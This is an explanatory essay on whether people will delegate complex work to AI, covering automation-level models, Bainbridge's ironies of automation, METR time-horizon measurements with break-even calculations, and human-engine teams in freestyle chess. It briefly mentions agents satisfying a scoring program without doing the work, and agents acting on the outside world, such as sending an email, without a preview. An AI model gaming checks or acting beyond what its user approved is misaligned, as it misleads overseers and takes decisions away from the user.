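# Will people delegate complex work to AI? Forecasts, interfaces and the evidence on working together

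## What it means to delegate work to a machine

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write software, search through files, compare offers and send messages, and the tasks they can finish grow longer each year. Whether people hand over a task, keep it or share it with an AI system depends on more than whether the system can do it. People may keep a task that a machine does well because they would be blamed for a mistake, or because checking the result would take as long as producing it. They may also hand over a task that the machine does rather badly if little depends on it.

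Most of these systems are language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and can answer questions, write and reason in ordinary language. An agent is a language model that takes actions in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. For example, an agent can log in to a website and cancel a subscription, rather than just explain how to do it as a chatbot would.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) defines delegation as the transfer of authority to execute a task, but points out that the user hands over more than execution. A request such as "fix a piece of code" leaves most of the work unspecified. The agent has to interpret the request, plan, choose actions and report on what it did, and at each stage it can fulfil the request in a way the user did not want. Delegation in the full sense therefore means giving a system the authority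 to carry out a task on one's behalf and to decide how to do it.

### One email, four arrangements

A student who needs a professor to clarify something about a project can use software in several ways. She can use it as a tool, writing the message in a mail program that underlines her typing errors and making every choice about the message herself. She can take advice from a language model, asking how formal to be and what to mention, then write the message herself and ignore half of the suggestions. She can share the task with the model: she explains what confuses her, the model produces a draft, she cuts a paragraph, the model reworks the rest, and she sends the message. Or she can delegate the task by telling an agent to clear up the question with the professor, and the agent reads her meeting notes, then writes and sends an email.

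The professor might receive the same words each time, but the cases differ in who decided the content and whether the student could stop the message before it was sent. There is no sharp line between sharing and delegating, since an agent may draft everything alone and then wait for approval. Engineers who worked on remotely controlled vehicles in the 1970s distinguished between "sharing" and "trading" control. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when the person hands a task over completely and may later take it back.

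Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science undergraduates a version of this errand and four other tasks: finding a payment deadline in a folder, comparing internship offers, planning a two-day schedule and checking that an assignment was ready to submit. The students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, and rated each task on scales from 1 to 5. They trusted the agent least with the email (a mean of 3.10) and most wanted it to ask before acting on that task (4.65). Checking the assignment carried higher stakes but didn't produce the same reaction. Students also regretted actions that the agent took without a preview, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret.

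Their explanation is that an email is both irreversible and visible to an outsider. This is plausible, and it fits Eric Horvitz's older rule that software should weigh the expected drawbacks of acting against those of deferring to its user. But the explanation rests on one task of the five, because only the email left the student's machine. In the assignment task, the agent found the right file but did not submit it. The result could also partly reflect the awkwardness of writing to a professor.

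### Licklider's partnership

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had turned to computing, wrote about sharing intellectual work with computers before suitable computers existed. In 1957 he kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, though he admitted that one person observing himself was a poor sample. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, but each experimenter had measured the noise differently. It took him several hours of calculation to make the data comparable, and then a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

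In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a division of labour between people and computers. People would set the goals, formulate hypotheses, ask questions, define criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very improbable situations for which the program had no routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, plot graphs and do the clerical work that fills the time between decisions. It would also attempt some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but in a "clearly secondary status". Licklider qualified this division by saying that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and that in many operations the human and computer contributions would blend too thoroughly to separate neatly.

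The computers of Licklider's day solved problems that someone had formulated completely in advance, and an unforeseen case halted the whole process. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week receives a 20-foot sheet of numbers that suggest a tactic worth simulating. Licklider wanted a machine that could help while the person was still working out what the problem was.

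Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future" to machines alone, after a "fairly long interim" of partnership. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. That range is too wide to predict a date, but he did commit himself to an order of events, in which people first work alone, then with computers, and finally computers work alone. The middle stage may well last longer for some kinds of work than for others.

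### Ten levels, then four scales

Dividing work by whether people or machines did it better was common at the time. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts had published a list that rated people better at improvising, inductive reasoning and judgment, and machines better at quick responses, smooth application of force and deductive reasoning. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the list is obviously out of date because sensors and computers now outperform people in several of its categories, and specialists have met repeatedly without agreeing on a replacement.

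Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) dealt with undersea vehicles and mechanical arms that an operator controls from a distance. To describe how much of a single task the computer does in such work, the report proposed ten levels of automation, whereas most people thought of a system as either automated or not. The table gives the levels in the form that later became standard, with the student's email as an illustration.

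| Level | What the computer does | The email to the professor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | The student writes and sends it |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every way of raising the question |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It offers three drafts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It offers one draft |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It sends the draft after a yes |
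| 6 | Gives the person limited time to veto, then acts | It sends the draft in ten minutes unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It sends the email and shows her a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | It sends the email and shows a copy if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | It sends the email and may or may not mention it |
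| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | It writes to the professor whenever its program calls for it |

If the student is asleep, the system does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6, where her silence counts as consent. Level 5 clearly has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve, correct or complete some of the system's steps.

Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, but Sheridan and Verplank never meant them to. A more basic problem is that the single scale combines different things. Levels 2 to 4 concern how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 concern permission, and levels 7 to 9 concern reporting. An agent that can search a thousand files on its own but needs a person's approval to send one email has no obvious place on the scale.

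*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) deals with this by splitting a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the student's email, the agent might gather and analyse at a high level (it finds the notes and works out which requirement is unclear), decide at a medium level (it proposes a single message) and act at a low level (she presses send). A mail program that sends her own finished text at nine the next morning has the opposite profile, because she does everything except the last step. Judging by their ratings, Pochampally's students mostly wanted the first profile for the email. They were content to let the agent find and plan things, but objected when it acted on the outside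 world unprompted.

Parasuraman and colleagues also insisted that automation changes human activity rather than merely replacing it. Sheridan called the activity that remains supervisory control and divided it into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the outcome. In the 1970s, teaching meant specifying every step. To remove a nut from a bolt with one experimental arm, an operator pressed buttons to store a sequence: grasp the nut, turn it 180 degrees, pull, and, if the pull met more than a set force, go back and turn again. The arm then repeated the loop by itself until the nut came free, so the operator had delegated the labour but few of the decisions about how to do it.

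Coding agents receive no such script. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents on their own tasks and asked them to draw diagrams of their routines. The developers taught the agent after reviewing its work, by explaining what it got wrong, rather than before it started, as in Sheridan's sequence. Waiting had also become a separate stage. Some developers fixed code by hand, and some put guidance they kept repeating into files the agent could reuse. Because the participants were all volunteers who regularly used such agents, and there were few of them, the study can describe what supervision consists of but not how common or effective each habit is.

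### Bainbridge's ironies

Decades before coding agents existed, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge asked whether people can do the supervising that automation leaves them. Her examples in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) came from chemical and power plants and aircraft cockpits. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible, and the operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator's remaining duties are to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

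Take-over is the harder of the two. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and sends it swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a veteran who has spent a year watching screens may have become inexperienced again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people need to recall things often to recall them well. The operator also lacks a sense of what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense, but an emergency doesn't allow the time. Bainbridge argues that automation leaves the operator with less skill when he needs more than average, because take-over usually happens when something has gone wrong.

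Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The plant's owners installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and on more information than a person can, so the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen. He can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge asks what standard he can use if the owners brought in the computer because human judgment was inadequate for the job, and she calls his task impossible.

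Supervising an automated system is also unpleasant work. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process to manual.

Her remedies cost money or give up some of the automation. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on simulators. Alarms could watch for rare events, and further alarms could monitor those alarms. Automatic systems should fail obviously, without masking a fault until it is out of control. She thought the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, might need the greatest investment in training. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) later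 treated intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, so that they still know what is going on when the automation stops. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used case studies from three fields that rely on critical technology to identify where the ironies persisted.

Bainbridge's concerns about speed apply less to delegating office work or programming than the frequent citations of her work might suggest. A power plant can fail within seconds, but a reader can spend an hour on a report that an agent wrote overnight. Some work is also much easier to check than to do. The argument about skill carries over better, because someone who no longer writes contracts will gradually get worse at spotting a bad clause. Mittal and colleagues also questioned 73 experienced users of agents, who rated more severe failures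 as harder to notice. These ratings are opinions, not measurements, but they fit what Bainbridge would have expected.

### Augmentation and synergy

Bainbridge mentions a 1980 experiment in which a computer aid made the whole system perform worse. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. So a person working with a computer can do worse than the person alone, and anyone who claims that people and AI work well together has to specify the comparison.

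There are two standard comparisons. Augmentation means the person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means the person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone.

Suppose a clerk and an AI system each judge the same 100 expense claims as valid or invalid. Alone, the clerk gets 70 right and the AI gets 85. They are both right on 62 claims, only the AI is right on 23, only the clerk is right on 8, and both are wrong on 7. The clerk then reviews the claims again, this time seeing the AI's verdict before she settles each one. Where only the AI is right, she accepts its verdict 15 times and overrules it 8 times. Where only she is right, she keeps her own verdict 5 times and accepts the AI's 3 times. Those 3 are cases of overreliance, which is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. Together they get 62 + 15 + 5 = 82 claims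 right. That is more than the clerk's 70, so the AI has augmented her, but it is less than the AI's 85, so there is no synergy and the firm would have made fewer mistakes by using the AI alone.

The same result comes from starting with the machine's score, adding the machine's errors that the person caught and subtracting the machine's right answers that she overruled:

85 + 5 − 8 = 82

Synergy requires the clerk to catch more errors than she introduces, which pairs in experiments have rarely managed. It was possible here, since the pair would have got 93 claims right if she had always known when to trust the AI over herself. The possible gain shrinks as the AI improves, because an AI that gets 98 claims right leaves her only two errors to catch and 98 correct answers that she could wrongly change. When the person is the stronger partner, the two tests are the same, since beating the person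 then means beating both.

The right comparison depends on what the firm is free to do. If the law requires a clerk's signature on every claim, the useful comparison is between the pair's 82 and the clerk's 70. If the software may run alone, it is between the pair's 82 and the software's 85, and the pair also costs the firm the clerk's wages. Accuracy also leaves out the size of the errors and who is responsible for them: the five errors the clerk caught might be on the five largest claims, and a firm may want a person who can answer for a refusal. Licklider predicted augmentation. He expected the partnership to think much more effectively "than man alone", and did not compare it with the machine alone, which in 1960 could do very little.

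The most reliable way to measure these scores in practice is a randomized trial, which assigns people or cases by chance to different conditions, such as working with AI and working without it, so that differences in results are unlikely to come from differences between the groups. A trial with only those two conditions can establish augmentation, but testing for synergy also requires running the AI alone on the same work.

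## How the length of tasks AI can finish bears on delegation

METR, a non-profit organisation, tests how much AI agents can do without help. It reports an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can keep working. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

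When AI can finish longer tasks, people can delegate more work to it. Whether delegating saves anything also depends on how long they spend explaining the task, checking the result and repairing it.

### How METR measures the horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR times tasks and tests agents on them. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring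 program without doing the work.

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. One way to write it is:

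p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is 0.5. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 0.8 on the same curve.

An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length can still be reliable on some of them and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters because people choose which tasks to delegate. If a user could recognise the tasks that the agent always fails and keep those for herself, and the agent completed half of its attempts on the mixed third, it would succeed on about 75% of the tasks she delegated.

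### The trend is firmer than the values

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% horizon and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

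Estimates of how quickly the time horizon doubles vary. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. METR (2026) then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Starting from one hour, two years of growth would bring the horizon to about 11 hours at the seven-month rate, 64 hours at the four-month rate and nearly 300 hours at the 89-day rate. Forecasts of how much work people will delegate therefore depend heavily on which rate the forecaster assumes will continue.

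In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20% and made the recent trend a little less steep. The uncertainty around any single estimate is much larger. As Lee points out, METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to establish an upper limit.

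The human timings are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis without treating those timings as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task is harder than it appears from the times of only those who finished it. METR suspects an error in the opposite direction, because its contractors are new to each task and probably take longer than someone who does such work every day. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this. For now, there is good evidence that horizons on these tasks have grown exponentially, but much weaker evidence for any particular number of hours.

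METR has since added tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the rest of the title that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### What a drop from 80% to 50% costs

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a graph based on a 50% success rate does not address reliability at all. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that Mythos Preview's success on METR's tasks would look less complete if the required success rate were 80% or 95%.

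Claude Opus 4.5 is a good example of the difference. On METR's older set of tasks it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The two values determine how steep the curve is. The odds of success are 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon and even at the 50% horizon, and in the formula above the odds equal (h / t)^b. With both times in minutes:

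(289 / 27)^b = 4, so b = ln 4 / ln 10.7 ≈ 0.58

Doubling the length of a task therefore multiplies the odds of success by 2^−0.58, or about two-thirds. On this curve, the model would finish 71% of one-hour tasks, 53% of four-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. Because the decline is gradual, the 50% horizon is long, but a person who needs high reliability can delegate only very short tasks. Extending the curve to 95% gives a horizon of less than two minutes, though this is only an extrapolation. METR does not publish horizons at 99% because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

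GPT-5's success rate fell more steeply with task length than Opus 4.5's. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled but the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes, so someone who wanted the work done right four times in five gained almost nothing.

That comparison covers only two models, and the gap for Opus 4.5 is unusually wide. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which the 80% horizon is roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon, compared with an eleventh for Opus 4.5. METR finds very similar trends at both levels over longer periods. The 80% horizon has also risen from half an hour to about 4 hours with Mythos Preview.

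### When handing over a task saves time

Suppose a person can do a task herself in H hours. If she delegates it, she spends I hours on instructions and R hours on reviewing the result. The agent succeeds with probability p, and when it fails she does the whole task herself. Her expected time is:

I + R + (1 − p)H

Delegating saves time on average only if I + R, the time spent instructing and reviewing, is less than pH, the agent's chance of success times the hours the task would take the person herself. In a hypothetical four-hour task with an agent that succeeds half the time, 45 minutes of instructing and reviewing gives an expected total of 0.75 + 2 = 2.75 hours, which saves her an hour and a quarter. If instructing and reviewing the same agent take 2.25 hours, the expected total is 4.25 hours, and doing the task herself would be faster.

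With the shorter review, delegation would be worthwhile even if the agent succeeded only one time in five. A 50% success rate can therefore be useful if failures are quick to spot, contrary to what Marcus's objection might suggest. Longer tasks also allow more time for supervision. On the curve for Opus 4.5, the limit on supervision time, pH, is about 43 minutes for a one-hour task and 3.4 hours for an eight-hour task. But as a share of the task's length, that limit falls from 71% to 43%, so delegating long tasks is worthwhile only if reviewing them does not take proportionately as long.

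H has to be the time the task would take the person who would otherwise do it. METR compares its timings to those of a new hire or a freelance contractor with little knowledge of the project. Suppose a task that takes such a person four hours takes the project's own developer one hour. The agent's chance of success is still 50%, so the developer would spend 45 minutes instructing and reviewing, plus an expected 30 minutes redoing failed work. Delegation would then take 1.25 hours on average, longer than the hour the developer would need without the agent. METR's trials with developers, some of whom worked on their own projects, test this situation more directly than its time horizon does.

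The calculation so far assumes that the person catches every failure. Suppose instead that she catches a share d of them and that each one she misses costs C hours later, perhaps because a colleague builds on a wrong figure. Her expected time becomes:

I + R + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)C]

The table uses the same four-hour task and 45 minutes of instructing and reviewing. In the second row, she catches 80% of failures and loses 20 hours to each one she misses.

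| Review | Agent succeeds 50% of the time | Agent succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every failure | 2.75 hours | 1.55 hours |
| Catches 80% of failures | 4.35 hours | 2.19 hours |

With imperfect review, delegating a task to the 50% agent takes longer than the four hours needed to do it by hand, while the 80% agent still saves nearly half the time. The 50% agent leaves an undetected error in one task out of 10, and the 80% agent in one out of 25. Delegation stops saving time when a missed error wastes more than 16.5 hours with the 50% agent, or about 65 hours with the 80% agent. The 80% horizon is therefore the better guide to what people can sensibly delegate when mistakes are hard to spot and serious. Where a test immediately exposes every failure, the 50% horizon may be enough.

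In real work, d and C are unlikely to be independent. The users Mittal and colleagues questioned rated more severe failures as harder to notice, which would mean that reviewers catch the smallest share of the most damaging errors. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* likewise reports that work OpenAI's agents had apparently finished could contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. The formula is also biased against agents in some respects, because people make mistakes in their own work too, and an agent's failed attempt may leave a draft worth keeping.

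Whether to delegate a task also depends on what the agent costs to run. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 a run, had estimated expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. METR considers its estimate for people very uncertain, but the test includes computing costs, which a comparison of working hours leaves out.

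### From test tasks to paid work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can score the result. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely penalize mistakes and seldom require using a limited resource sparingly, and Witkin considers the group of people who supplied the timings small and biased. METR largely agrees about the lack of realism. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores. In other domains, METR found similar exponential growth but different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

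OpenAI's GDPval benchmark comes closer to paid work. Margondai and colleagues describe 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each of which ends in a deliverable piece of work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and compared the outputs without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The best model of 2025 matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the tasks, after performance roughly tripled in one model generation.

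Success in GDPval is not quite the same as p in the break-even formula, because a report that is worse than an expert's may still be good enough for the client, and one that is slightly better may contain an error that makes it unusable. Agreement among the graders was also limited, which suggests that reviewing such work is slow or uncertain. Margondai and colleagues object to the claim that models do these tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people, because it counts only the cost of running the model. This is equivalent to setting I and R to zero in the formula.

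The best recent evidence on real tasks comes from AI companies' staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished its researchers' tasks unaided. From March to October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. By the break-even rule, a researcher with a three-hour task could spend about 41 minutes instructing and reviewing in March before delegation stopped saving her time, and about 83 minutes in October. These are the company's own estimates, and AI research is not typical office work, but the tasks were ones somebody needed done.

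The tasks AI can finish are shorter when higher reliability is required. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes for Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, and argues that extrapolating METR's results overstates the length of real tasks AI can finish by a factor of 41 for Google and 33 for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap comes from the human timings, since a specialist may finish in a tenth of the time that a generally skilled programmer needs. An 80% horizon of minutes is also compatible with the same agents succeeding on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, because success can fall slowly with length, as it did for Opus 4.5. A manager who looked at only one of these two figures would misjudge what to delegate.

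### Why work that is easy to check goes first

Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have tried to identify the features that make a task suitable for delegation (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026, *Intelligent AI Delegation*). They say delegation transfers responsibility and accountability as well as authority. The features they use to classify tasks include complexity, the consequences of failure, how much background the task requires and how subjective success is. How closely someone must supervise the work depends heavily on verifiability, meaning how difficult and expensive it is to check the outcome.

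If a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, the person who requested it does not need to trust whoever produced it. Open-ended research has no such test, so the person requesting it needs either an agent she has good reason to trust or expensive human oversight. Tomašev and colleagues borrow from the economics of the firm, which compares the cost of doing work in-house with the cost of contracting it out and monitoring the contractor. Monitoring an agent costs little for routine tasks, but it may cost so much for high-stakes tasks that delegating to a human is cheaper. People who watch their costs will therefore hand over easily checked work first, because R is small, d is close to 1, and even a mediocre p is enough.

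The way developers train AI systems also favors work that is easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a system attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can tell success from failure. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy to automate. So agents have been improving fastest at the work that is easiest to review.

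METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

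OpenAI's internal results don't fit neatly with the idea that agents do better at work that is easy to verify, as software is supposed to be. TechRadar reports that between August and October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analytical ones, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. The communication tasks may have been shorter, or researchers may accept a passable summary more readily than passable code. Either way, being able to test software does not ensure that an agent can write it.

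A task can also be easy to check and still risky to delegate, because the check may come too late. Tomašev and colleagues therefore treat reversibility as a separate feature of a task and want tighter limits on an agent's authority where its actions cannot be undone, much as Pochampally's students did with the email to the professor.

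## Chess: players and engines as a team

Chess has one of the longest records of people and machines doing the same job together. Chess engines are programs that evaluate positions and propose moves. Grandmasters could still beat the best engines in the mid-1990s but had no realistic chance 20 years later. In between, players entered tournaments paired with an engine, a team they call a centaur.

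### Advanced Chess and the amateurs of 2005

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls wondering what would happen if people and machines played as partners, and hoping for the highest level of chess ever seen. He tried it in 1998, playing Veselin Topalov in an "Advanced Chess" match in León, Spain. Each player had 60 minutes a game and could consult an engine, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. The six games ended 3–3, and The Independent reported that Kasparov won a play-off of fast games without computers. A year later, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 under similar conditions. Because both sides had engines, neither match tested whether a player with an engine was better than an engine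 alone.

Freestyle tournaments, held online from 2005, made that comparison possible because entrants could use any help they liked or leave an engine to play by itself. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, went out of the first tournament before the quarter-finals. When four entrants were left, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest player on the planet was a grandmaster with a computer.

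Four days later two amateurs from New Hampshire won. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who played as ZackS, had Elo ratings of 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters usually have 2500 or more. The Elo scale predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and a colleague rated above 2600, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping ZackS, which he denied, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005).

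Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces the passage. The economist Tyler Cowen later used freestyle chess as a model for the labour market in his book *Average Is Over* (2013). He expected high earnings to go to people who work well with intelligent machines, even if they are not the best at the task itself.

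A single four-game final is weak evidence for a theory of work. A July 2007 rating list in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) ranked ZackS 33rd of 118 entrants, with a freestyle rating of 2616 after 65 games. The programmer Vasik Rajlich's team was rated 2740, so ZackS could expect to score about a third of the points against it. But the two amateurs who made up ZackS were still rated above Tony Kosten, an English grandmaster, at 2560. The longer record therefore supports Kasparov's point that skill with engines could make up for a large deficit in chess skill, though it does not show that the amateurs were the best freestyle team.

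### What the person added, and what she cost

The winners described their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They picked about three candidate moves, based on their own experience or on what the engines agreed on. Each analysed different moves, and when one found a strong move, they looked at it together and compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They also knew from long use which kinds of position each engine tended to misjudge.

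Openings and time mattered as much as the choice of moves. Stephen had tested his opening against Dobrov in hundreds of engine games, and on move 16 he played an idea he had found in a recent correspondence game. By then ZackS had gained two minutes from the per-move bonus, while Dobrov was down to about 54 of his 60. ZackS later used that lead to investigate which plans worked. On move 23 nearly every engine preferred a quiet pawn move, but ZackS chose a queen move because it would force Dobrov to misplace his queen.

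People could also exploit an engine's horizon, the limit of how far ahead it has calculated. In the 2007 final the team Flyingfatman faced Mission Control, an engine running alone on 32 processors. The team chose a sharp opening and played a rare move that was not among the engine's stored opening moves. The engine kept playing fast when it needed more time to calculate. On move 24 the team started an attack that depended on a sacrifice six moves later. By the time Mission Control's calculations reached the sacrifice, its position was lost, and it resigned.

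Engines were also predictable. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how Alcala, a leading freestyle player, saw an automatic engine lose with a particular defence in 2014 and prepared for that defence before his own game against the engine.

A human partner also brought disadvantages. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, points out that an engine on its own wastes no time operating software and can calculate throughout the opponent's turn. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists games from that tournament in which a player entered the wrong move by mistake.

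Trusting the engines could do as much harm as interfering with them. Erdogan Günes had a winning queen check in one game of the 2014 event, but he exchanged queens instead because several engines rated the check as no better than a draw. The check won because of a rook sacrifice whose benefit appeared only about ten moves later. While Günes was thinking, his opponent was analysing the check with the engine Komodo and saw how strong it was. In tests after the game, Stockfish took three minutes to find the move and Houdini took 80. A different engine, or more time, could have corrected the wrong evaluation that Günes accepted.

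### Whether the pairs beat the engines

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that centaurs consistently took first place in the eight freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, but reports from the time complicate that account. Zor_champ, the winner of the second event, relied on Hydra's special hardware, and it is unclear how much its human members did. Rajlich came second with his engine Rybka, which also came third playing unassisted. Nickel writes in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the organisers planned slower games for the next event so that people could play a more constructive part.

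In 2007 Mission Control came first of 112 in the main event (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007) but sixth of ten in the final. Centaurs, which are teams of humans and engines, took the top places in the final, although one of the three teams that tied for second let its engine play without human intervention in seven of its nine games.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared the moves of centaurs and engines, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 freestyle performances and a similar number by engines from the same years. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choices, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. The comparison slightly favors the engines because many of their games had longer time limits.

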